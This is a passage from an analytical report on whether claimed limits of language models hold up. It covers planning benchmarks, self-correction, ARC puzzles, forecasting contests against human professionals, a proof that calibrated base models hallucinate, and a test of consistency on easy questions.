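A model that fails under every scaffold anyone has tried might still succeed under another one. In the spring of 2026, a skeptic could have pointed to BP35, where Opus 4.6 scored zero with and without the Duke scaffold. By September, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each completed all 25 public games in Schema, so the failure on BP35 was not a function limit. But these were newer models, so we can't tell from their success whether Opus 4.6 lacked something only training could provide or just needed a better scaffold. To find out, somebody would have to run Opus 4.6 in Schema.

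Repeated failure is stronger evidence when the scaffolds differ in relevant ways. Testing ten scaffolds that all discard the model's reasoning is little better than testing one. A good set would include the developer's own settings, persistent memory, code execution and a way to check predictions, with some evidence that each part was working. If the model still failed, the cause would more likely be in its weights, though that would still be a delivery limit.

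The comparison also can't show what a new model would change, because it holds the model fixed, and the model is what developers change most often. In March 2026, trying other scaffolds with Opus 4.6 couldn't have shown how the next models would do. Nine months later, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard scaffold, while Opus 4.6 had scored 0.50% at the launch with a similarly minimal one. The scaffold can't explain that gain, though some of it may come from practice on similar games, since developers could study the public ones once ARC Prize had released them.

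## Limit claims that expired when training absorbed the function

The fourth test for a limit claim, also original to this report, compares models instead of scaffolds by checking whether a later model performed a task without the scaffold an earlier model needed to perform it. If so, training absorbed the scaffold's function, and the limit belonged to the earlier model or to how its developer trained it, not to language models in general.

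For a fair comparison, testers have to switch off the later model's tools, give it problems it can't have memorized, and keep the same standard of success. Few comparisons meet all these conditions. The best-known claims of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and concern planning, self-correction and unfamiliar puzzles. Scores from before 2025 appear here as history because developers have long since replaced the models.

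### Planning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) wrote in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They used "planning" to mean finding a series of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal, where each action has fixed conditions and effects.

Much of their evidence came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests based on problems from the International Planning Competition. One kind of problem, Blocksworld, requires rearranging stacks of blocks. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, a correct plan is to lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B and stack it on A. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4 got about 35% right, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the paper, got 59%.

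The scores fell sharply when the researchers gave the blocks and actions misleading names. GPT-4 solved at most 26 of the 600 problems in this version, called Mystery Blocksworld. New names make no difference to a classical planner, an ordinary program that searches through possible actions. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving something close to a plan they had seen before.

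One objection is that the renaming was unfair. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that the new descriptions went against normal English, with objects that "feast" on one another, and that a version with random strings would baffle most people too. But GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the researchers gave it a translation back into the ordinary names, so the strange vocabulary was not the whole problem.

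The scaffold that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, LLM-Modulo, leaves the checking to other software:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A checker, such as the plan-validation program VAL, tests whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.
3. If the plan fails, the scaffold tells the model what went wrong and requests another.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the scaffold reaches its limit on attempts.

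With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, language models solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems tested and 70% of the package-delivery problems in Logistics. They solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because a checker can't help much if the model never proposes a good plan. The paper also says that plans checked this way would make better training data than unchecked ones, which is one way training could absorb the checker's work.

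OpenAI released an early version of o1 seven months later. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones without an outside checker (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). They then replaced the names with new random strings, in case o1 had seen the Mystery problems in training. o1 solved 37.3% of these, while earlier models had solved none. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues reported that it also solved 94% of the Logistics problems (*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, 2024).

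o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, whose shortest solutions took at least 20 steps. Of the problems with no solution, it recognized 27% as impossible, but for 54% it produced a complete plan that couldn't work. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with the classical planner Fast Downward and found that even the best of them did not plan robustly.

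A harder test soon produced different results. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools. Their prompt contained the rules, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the plans only afterward, for scoring. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model solved, including a 2026 model that the researchers added in a revision.

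| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu had won a track of the 2023 competition. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core, so more time or hardware might have raised its score. Still, the models solved many problems far beyond three to five blocks. GPT-5 produced one correct plan of 1,729 steps. At a constant error rate of 1% per step, a plan that long would be correct about once in 35 million attempts.

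Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had some help from memory. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognized four of the domains despite the random names, for instance by working out that a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid was Sokoban. If this recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less in those four domains than in the others. But after the renaming it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others.

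Some of the original criticism is still correct. Corrêa and colleagues note that a language model uses vastly more computing power than a classical planner, which often finishes in seconds. A model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid, and classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan. In Rovers, one of the eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 problems, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. These are good reasons for an engineer to choose a classical planner or add a checker. But they don't show that language models can't plan, since the classical planners also left at least a third of the problems unsolved overall.

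### Self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could improve its own answers without outside feedback, which the paper called intrinsic self-correction. It found that models struggled to do this and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that accuracy fell on every benchmark Huang and colleagues used. The word "Yet" in the 2023 title limited the claim to the models of the time.

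A little arithmetic shows how a second look can make answers worse. Suppose a model's first answers have accuracy *a*. When it reviews them, it spoils a right answer with probability *r* and repairs a wrong one with probability *w*. Its accuracy after the review is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If a model's initial accuracy *a* is 80%, and on review it spoils 5% of its right answers (*r*) and repairs 15% of its wrong ones (*w*), its accuracy falls to 79%. This happens even though *w* is three times *r*, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. At that starting accuracy, review helps only if *w* is more than four times *r*.

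Kambhampati and colleagues described a case of this in 2024. They gave GPT-4 graph-coloring problems, in which the solver colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it reviewed its own work, it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended with a wrong one, which lowered its overall score.

The scaffolds that worked got their feedback from people, tools such as a code interpreter, or other models. A reliable outside checker lowers *r* to zero because it stops the process once an answer is right. In the example above, accuracy would then rise to 83%. The scaffold determines whether a repair is needed, but the model still has to find it.

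Reinforcement learning encouraged models to check their work before answering. DeepSeek's training, described in the first section, rewarded correct final answers, so a chain of thought that caught a mistake before the final answer received a higher reward than one that didn't. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as double-checking their steps and fixing mistakes on their own.

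Kambhampati and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2024. They wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism from a model unless its training included "corrections data" as well as correct answers. They added in a footnote that developers could in principle train models to check plans, though without guarantees.

This case is less clear than planning because the later models faced a different task. Huang and colleagues studied models that reviewed an answer they had already given, whereas a reasoning model corrects its mistakes before it answers. A closer comparison would be to have a reasoning model review its own finished answers and measure *r* and *w*. If the function is to reach a right answer despite a mistake along the way, then training absorbed at least some of it. The evidence here is weaker if the function is to judge finished work.

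A model may also write text that looks like checking without checking anything. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, examined small models that had learned to imitate the written steps of search algorithms. Many of the steps broke the algorithm's rules, sometimes even when the final answer was right. A "wait" or "aha" in a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the model has found a mistake. Higher accuracy is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correction.

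An outside checker still helps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that putting o1 in a loop with one raised its scores further and guaranteed that any plan the system returned was valid. So models still can't correct themselves well enough to do without outside checks where mistakes have serious consequences.

### The first ARC benchmark

François Chollet's first ARC benchmark, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports Chollet's 2024 claim that LLMs of any size can't solve truly novel problems. He thought they only seem to reason because they have seen so many similar problems in training. At the time, LLMs did badly on ARC, while people found most of the puzzles fairly easy.

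In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, built a scaffold around GPT-4o. The scaffold had the model write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. It then ran them on the example pairs, which reliably exposed bad guesses, and used the results to choose which programs to apply to the new grid. Greenblatt reported a score of about 50% on the public test puzzles.

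Six months later ARC Prize tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on private puzzles. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It did better without Greenblatt's program-search scaffold than the earlier model had done with it.

But some of the repeated trying that the scaffold had done still happened outside o3. The tests combined 6 attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. OpenAI had also trained this version on many of the public training puzzles, which would have taught it what ARC puzzles are like, though not the rules of the ones in the test. Training had absorbed much of the scaffold's function, but at least the higher score also depended on a large number of attempts.

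In mid-2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models would reach 85% on ARC with Python and a simple loop. It gave only a 10% chance that LLMs would get there entirely on their own before a hybrid system like Greenblatt's did. The less likely event arguably happened first, if one ignores the cost and counts o3 as working on its own despite its repeated attempts.

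Chollet's broader claim, that models lack a general ability to handle novelty, is harder to evaluate. When models succeed on one test, people who believe the claim can point to a newer one, and ARC-AGI-3 served that purpose in the spring of 2026. But they need a fixed standard for novelty, because otherwise "novel" could come to mean whatever current models still fail at.

### The reply that the claim was about "pure" language models

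Skeptics can accept all of these results and reply that their claim was about pure language models, which only predict text, and that the systems that succeeded were something else. This reply is fair if they made this distinction beforehand, so it helps to look at what they wrote.

Kambhampati had partly made this distinction. The 2024 paper argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. A footnote said that chain-of-thought prompts and training on step-by-step data change the nature of the original prompt or training, which exempts much of what later made reasoning models work from the argument. But the paper also reported that chain-of-thought prompting and further training had done little for planning, and its title gave little hint that a change in training might be enough.

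After o1 came out, Valmeekam and colleagues began to distinguish LLMs from "Large Reasoning Models" (LRMs), partly following OpenAI's announcement, and described o1 as "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. OpenAI had published few details, so they were guessing how o1 worked. DeepSeek then published its methods, and in 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that such training leaves the architecture the same as any other LLM's and changes only which outputs are likely.

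During training, a checker separates successful attempts from failures, and the model learns from the successful ones. In the same paper, Kambhampati and colleagues call this partially "compiling the verifier signal" into the model, and compare it to running their LLM-Modulo framework at training time. They think this turns reasoning into retrieval, and they still recommend an outside checker. That may describe what happens inside the model well, but a correct plan for hundreds of blocks is just as usable if the model retrieved it.

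Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that recent progress came from combining neural networks with symbolic software, or programs that follow explicit rules. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 could both write and run code, and Grok 4 scored much higher on a difficult exam with tools than without them. Marcus quotes Chollet's remark that an LLM with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, the usual term for such hybrids.

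Marcus did recommend hybrids in advance. The essay quotes a 2018 paper that called deep learning "one tool among many" and suggested integrating it with symbolic systems. It also quotes a 2022 article that argued for "hybrid models" and said that training ever larger networks on more data would not be enough to fix reasoning errors. Tools and reinforcement learning have since become standard, so Marcus deserves some credit.

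Marcus's claims extended beyond pure language models. In his 2026 post *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he quotes a passage from June 2025 about the prospects of LLMs "for the next decade". The passage covers models with and without reasoning, and says that anybody who thinks LLMs are a direct route to the kind of general AI that could transform society for the good is "kidding themselves". Marcus therefore can't treat every success of a reasoning model as outside the scope of his claims.

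The 2026 post also describes an experiment from Tufts University with robot-control models. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. On an unseen four-block version, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. This is good evidence that a planner helped those robots, but weak evidence about what leading language models can learn, since Gemini 3.1 Pro with its tools switched off did about as well as classical planners.

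Later in 2026 Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, whose leaked source contained a 3,167-line function full of ordinary if-then rules. Several readers objected that this made the word "neurosymbolic" nearly meaningless. One pointed out that OpenAI had used simple text matching to filter GPT-3's output, and another said that even checking a password at login would count as neurosymbolic. If any ordinary code around a model makes the system a hybrid, chatbots were hybrids from the start, and the claim about pure language models never applied to the products people used.

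The argument would be testable if a system counted as a hybrid only when symbolic software does part of the task while the system is running, as a code interpreter does when it multiplies. The o3 and Grok 4 results with tools would then support Marcus, and the planning results without tools would count against the need for a hybrid. Symbolic checkers may have helped train those planning models, but the models can make plans without them.

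A claim about the limits of pure language models gives little reassurance about risk. The skeptical argument needs a premise about the systems people will run, and developers can add tools to those systems and change how they train them. If Marcus is right that hybrids are more capable, AI systems will be able to do more than pure language models would suggest. One of his readers complained that this was an odd thing to celebrate, since it made bad outcomes seem more likely and closer.

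The distinction between pure models and other systems could still matter for timing. If overcoming a limit takes a new training method, inventing that method and making it work might take years. In the case of planning, o1 was released only seven months after the paper that exempted step-by-step training in a footnote. OpenAI was presumably already working on o1 when the paper appeared, so outsiders had no good way of knowing how long the limit would last.

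### What the record of failed claims predicts

Critics of the skeptics conclude much more broadly that every claim about what AI can't do will eventually prove false. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* mentions a pattern in which people say LLMs can never do something and then the next version does it, and recommends distrusting such claims by default. It notes that in 2020 some people in the field still doubted that a pure language model could ever complete "Three plus five equals".

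Nobody kept this record systematically, which is a problem because people repeat stories about claims that failed spectacularly but rarely report the ones that held for years. Vague claims never enter the record, because no result could settle them.

Selective memory could make limit claims seem to fail more often than they do. In an invented set of 100 claims, sixty are too vague to score, twenty have failed and twenty still stand. If people remember eighteen of the failures but only two of the survivors, 90% of the claims they remember will have failed. The true share is 50% among the testable claims and can't be determined for the rest.

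A vague claim can also avoid refutation if its meaning changes. PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities, researchers argue* quotes Kambhampati as saying in April 2025 that true discoveries require going beyond humanity's "knowledge closure", and that neither LLMs nor large reasoning models can do this. If the closure contains only what people already know, AI has since refuted the claim by proving new theorems. But in logic, the closure of a set of statements includes everything that follows from them. On that reading, a new proof from accepted axioms was already inside the closure, and the claim rules out only discoveries that need new observations of the world.

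The second reading is close to Kambhampati's view that an AI agent would have to act in the real world and learn from it. The reading may well be true of a model without contact with the world. But this is a delivery limit, because a developer can connect a model to a laboratory. Many dangerous things might also follow from what people already know.

Choosing a different set of predictions can reverse the impression that skeptics are usually wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and four of those had missed because the forecasters expected too much too soon. The four included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger selects for bold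 statements by famous people, which tend to be optimistic about AI, just as collections of failed limit claims select for pessimism.

Forecasts with a number and a date are better evidence, because forecasters can't reinterpret them later. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

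Todd's forecasts were among those that fell short. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters also expected METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

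The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

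The forecasters committed themselves before the results were in, so selective memory of failures can't explain these errors. The errors are good evidence that informed people recently expected too little of AI on measurable tasks. But forecasting 32% is not the same as claiming that 94% is impossible, so Todd's scoring doesn't give a failure rate for limit claims. It also reflects everything developers changed, including training, scaffolds and computing power, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from absorption.

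The forecasts were not independent either. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasters who guessed that it wouldn't could be wrong about several benchmarks for the same reason. Eighteen months of such errors are therefore closer to a few observations than to dozens. If progress slows, the next forecasts could be too high.

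Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and not all of them were too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and by Todd's account they were right. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. A person can therefore underestimate models' future test scores without underestimating how fast the economy will change.

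In all three cases, software could check whether an answer was right. A program can validate a plan, and mathematics problems and ARC puzzles come with answers. Kambhampati and colleagues noted in 2025 that most documented advances of reasoning models were on tasks with such checkers. A developer can use the same checker to choose between attempts in a scaffold and then to reward good attempts in training. The three cases therefore suggest that a limit claim is likely to expire if software can check the function's output, even if every current model fails.

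They add that the original model must get a problem right at least occasionally, or training has no successes to reward. Yet language models before o1 had solved almost none of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, and o1 solved more than half. OpenAI hasn't said what it trained o1 on, so o1 may have practiced on similar problems. If it didn't, skills learned on other problems carried over, and a score of zero on one task is weak evidence that training can't teach a model to do it.

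## Limit claims that still hold for whole systems

A limit claim meets the fifth test if the limit remains when a system may use any model, scaffold and tool, and if there is a reason to expect it to remain. Like the other four tests, this one was devised for this report. Theorems about a single forward pass fail it because a system can make more passes. Several other claims have met it so far, but some have much better support than others.

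A proved limit has a proof that covers every possible system. A conditional limit also has a proof, but the proof depends on an assumption that a developer can make false. A gap is something the best current systems have failed to do, with no argument that later ones must fail too.

| Kind of limit | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit | Nobody can beat chance at calling fair coin tosses in advance | Only a mistake in the argument |
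| Conditional limit | A model that has only learned to imitate its training text will state some falsehoods | A system that breaks an assumption of the proof |
| Gap | No model has met the standard that the research organization Epoch AI sets for its own employees | One model that meets it |

### Forecasting and the available evidence

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They applied this particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They contrasted forecasting with chess, where computers are far ahead because of human limitations. In forecasting, they argued, much of the error is "irreducible" because events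 are partly random, and trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The argument combines two claims, that nobody can forecast events perfectly and that people already forecast them about as well as anyone could, but mathematics supports only the first.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability *p* on all the available evidence, and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

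*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when the forecaster says exactly *p*, so the best possible expected score is *p*(1 − *p*). For an event with a 70% chance, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% can expect 0.22. One who says 100% will get a perfect score 70% of the time, but the expected score is 0.30. No model, scaffold or tool can get the expected score below 0.21 on the same evidence.

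New evidence can lower this limit, though. Suppose a private poll would raise the probability to 90% in half of such cases and lower it to 50% in the other half. The best expected score is then 0.09 in the first half and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. An AI system might gain an advantage this way by reading far more local news than any team of people could. The limit is proved for any given body of evidence, but people and AI systems may have different evidence, and people may not make full use of theirs.

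Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs more precision. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It isn't clear whether AI would count as "meaningfully" outperforming people if it beat them only by being better calibrated.

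### What the 2026 forecasting results test

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI forecasters, or bots. Many bots are whole systems. For example, one of Metaculus's own bots combines a language model with a news service. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would mean a tie, and a positive score would mean the bots were ahead.

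| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals still did better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. But they took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

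Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that a bot was leading the summer Cup on August 20 and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems went on to finish first and second, according to the news agency AFP, and no AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

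Similarly, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the best AI systems as roughly level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with newer AI forecasts requires adjusting for question difficulty.

These results refute the claim that AI could not match trained forecasters, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, lists the essay's forecasting and persuasion predictions among those that evidence has falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting. The Cup winner beat individual people, but the prediction was mainly about teams, and the winner of a large contest has often been lucky as well as skilled. Many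 of Metaculus's questions also aren't geopolitical, such as one in the spring about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

The results don't confirm a ceiling either. A tie shows that two forecasters are about equally good, but not how close either is to the best possible score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a raw success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. Average Brier scores have the same problem. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 in October 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. A score of 0.081 doesn't contradict the limit of 0.21, because many questions have more predictable answers. But nobody knows the true probabilities, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.081 was avoidable.

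If AI systems kept improving at other tasks but stayed level with people at forecasting for years, that would be better evidence of a ceiling. Metaculus's last two seasons were close to a tie, but two seasons are far too few to show that progress has stopped.

Small improvements near a ceiling would also be hard to detect. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 65%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0025. Luck shifts the difference on any one question by far more than that, so it would take about 1,300 independent questions for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. Metaculus's professionals answered 99 questions in the spring comparison.

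Market prices provide some evidence that little room is left. On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which they could simply copy. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This result is consistent with prices already reflecting most of the available evidence, but also with some forecasters having a small advantage that the data couldn't reveal.

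### Why some language models must state falsehoods

People often claim that language models will always hallucinate, meaning that they will state plausible falsehoods as facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to turn it into a chatbot.

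The proof compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Let *V* be the number of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the number that are false. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Call a statement "likely" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Use this as a test of truth, so that likely statements count as valid and all others as false.
2. Try the test on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half false statements picked at random.
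3. If the test accepts many false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/*E*. Together these probabilities add up, so the model must often produce falsehoods.
4. If the test rejects many valid statements, then much of the training text consists of statements that the model considers unlikely. A calibrated model produces unlikely statements about as often as they appear in the training text. Valid ones can make up only a small part of this output, at most *V*/*E*, so most of the rest must be false.

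Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate of the truth test) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of likely statements in the model's output and their share in the training text.

The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often the model will encounter a birthday it has never seen by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations in a sample that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the training data, their theorem implies that the base model's error rate is at least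 about 18% minus *δ*.

The proof doesn't depend on the transformer design or on predicting one word at a time. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real training text would probably lead to more hallucination. The theorem is therefore much broader than most of the proofs about transformers, but it still depends on calibration. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, included that condition in its title.

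Calibration here means reproducing the patterns of the training text, including how often questions get a definite answer. If questions about birthdays usually get a date in the text, a calibrated base model will usually output a date too, even when that date is a guess. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever its confidence is low gives definite answers less often than the text does, so it has a large *δ*, and the theorem no longer implies that it must make many errors.

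Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers what it can from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Hallucination is therefore a conditional limit on language models, and a developer can escape it by training the model to abstain.

The birthday theorem covers systems that learn birthdays only from their training examples, so it also doesn't apply to a system that can use a search tool to look them up in a reliable register. If no record exists, the system still can't give the right date except by luck, and it can avoid a false answer only by giving no answer. This is the same kind of limit as in forecasting, because the system lacks the information.

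Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after pretraining largely because of how developers score their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that guesses will score higher on such tests than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They suggest telling the model the penalty for mistakes in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% sure. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, while "I don't know" scores zero.

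Current models still rarely abstain when they should. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions without access to tools. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers on 2.2% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 on 5.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on 31%. Across all 18 models, the model declined to give a definite answer in only about 4% of the wrong responses. Most of the mistakes came from misreading pictures, so these error rates don't measure hallucination. In about 8% of the wrong responses, the model accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question.

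### Easy questions and consistency

Humanity's First Exam tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 such questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. Each model attempted every question six times. From these results, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers.

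| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. The figures for at least one success in 16 don't quite show this, since a model can succeed once by solving an easier variant and fail all the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on individual questions suggest that this happens. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts, and 97.5% right all four times, so it nearly always got about 2% of questions wrong. For those questions, "cannot" may be a fair description of the model as tested.

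This clustering also explains why the model gets all 16 answers right so often. If its mistakes were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would do so only about 70% of the time, not 92.4%. But clustered mistakes are harder to fix by voting. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. A majority vote would not have helped with those, though it could help with many of the others.

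Visual errors accounted for about 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them, since a model that misreads a picture goes on to reason from the misreading. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from high to low reasoning effort, its score for consistent answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

The exam shows less about how AI compares with people. Four people attempted the original version of each question, without calculators or other aids, and were right 90.8% of the time. That is lower than the best models' accuracy, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right. But people were most accurate on picture questions, which gave models the most trouble, and least accurate on mathematics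 and rule-following.

The questions also aren't typical of everyday use. The researchers kept only those that at least one model in a test group had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. But nearly all of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen to make those models fail.

The exam is weak evidence about whole systems because it allowed no tools. Kelly and colleagues excluded them so that the results would reflect the model and not its scaffold. An agent might enlarge part of a picture or run a program to count the objects in it, and the exam doesn't measure how much that would help. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 49.7% of the time, compared with 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

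### Office work and research

Epoch AI's tests are closer to the fifth test's standard because they give models tools and realistic tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to human work. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

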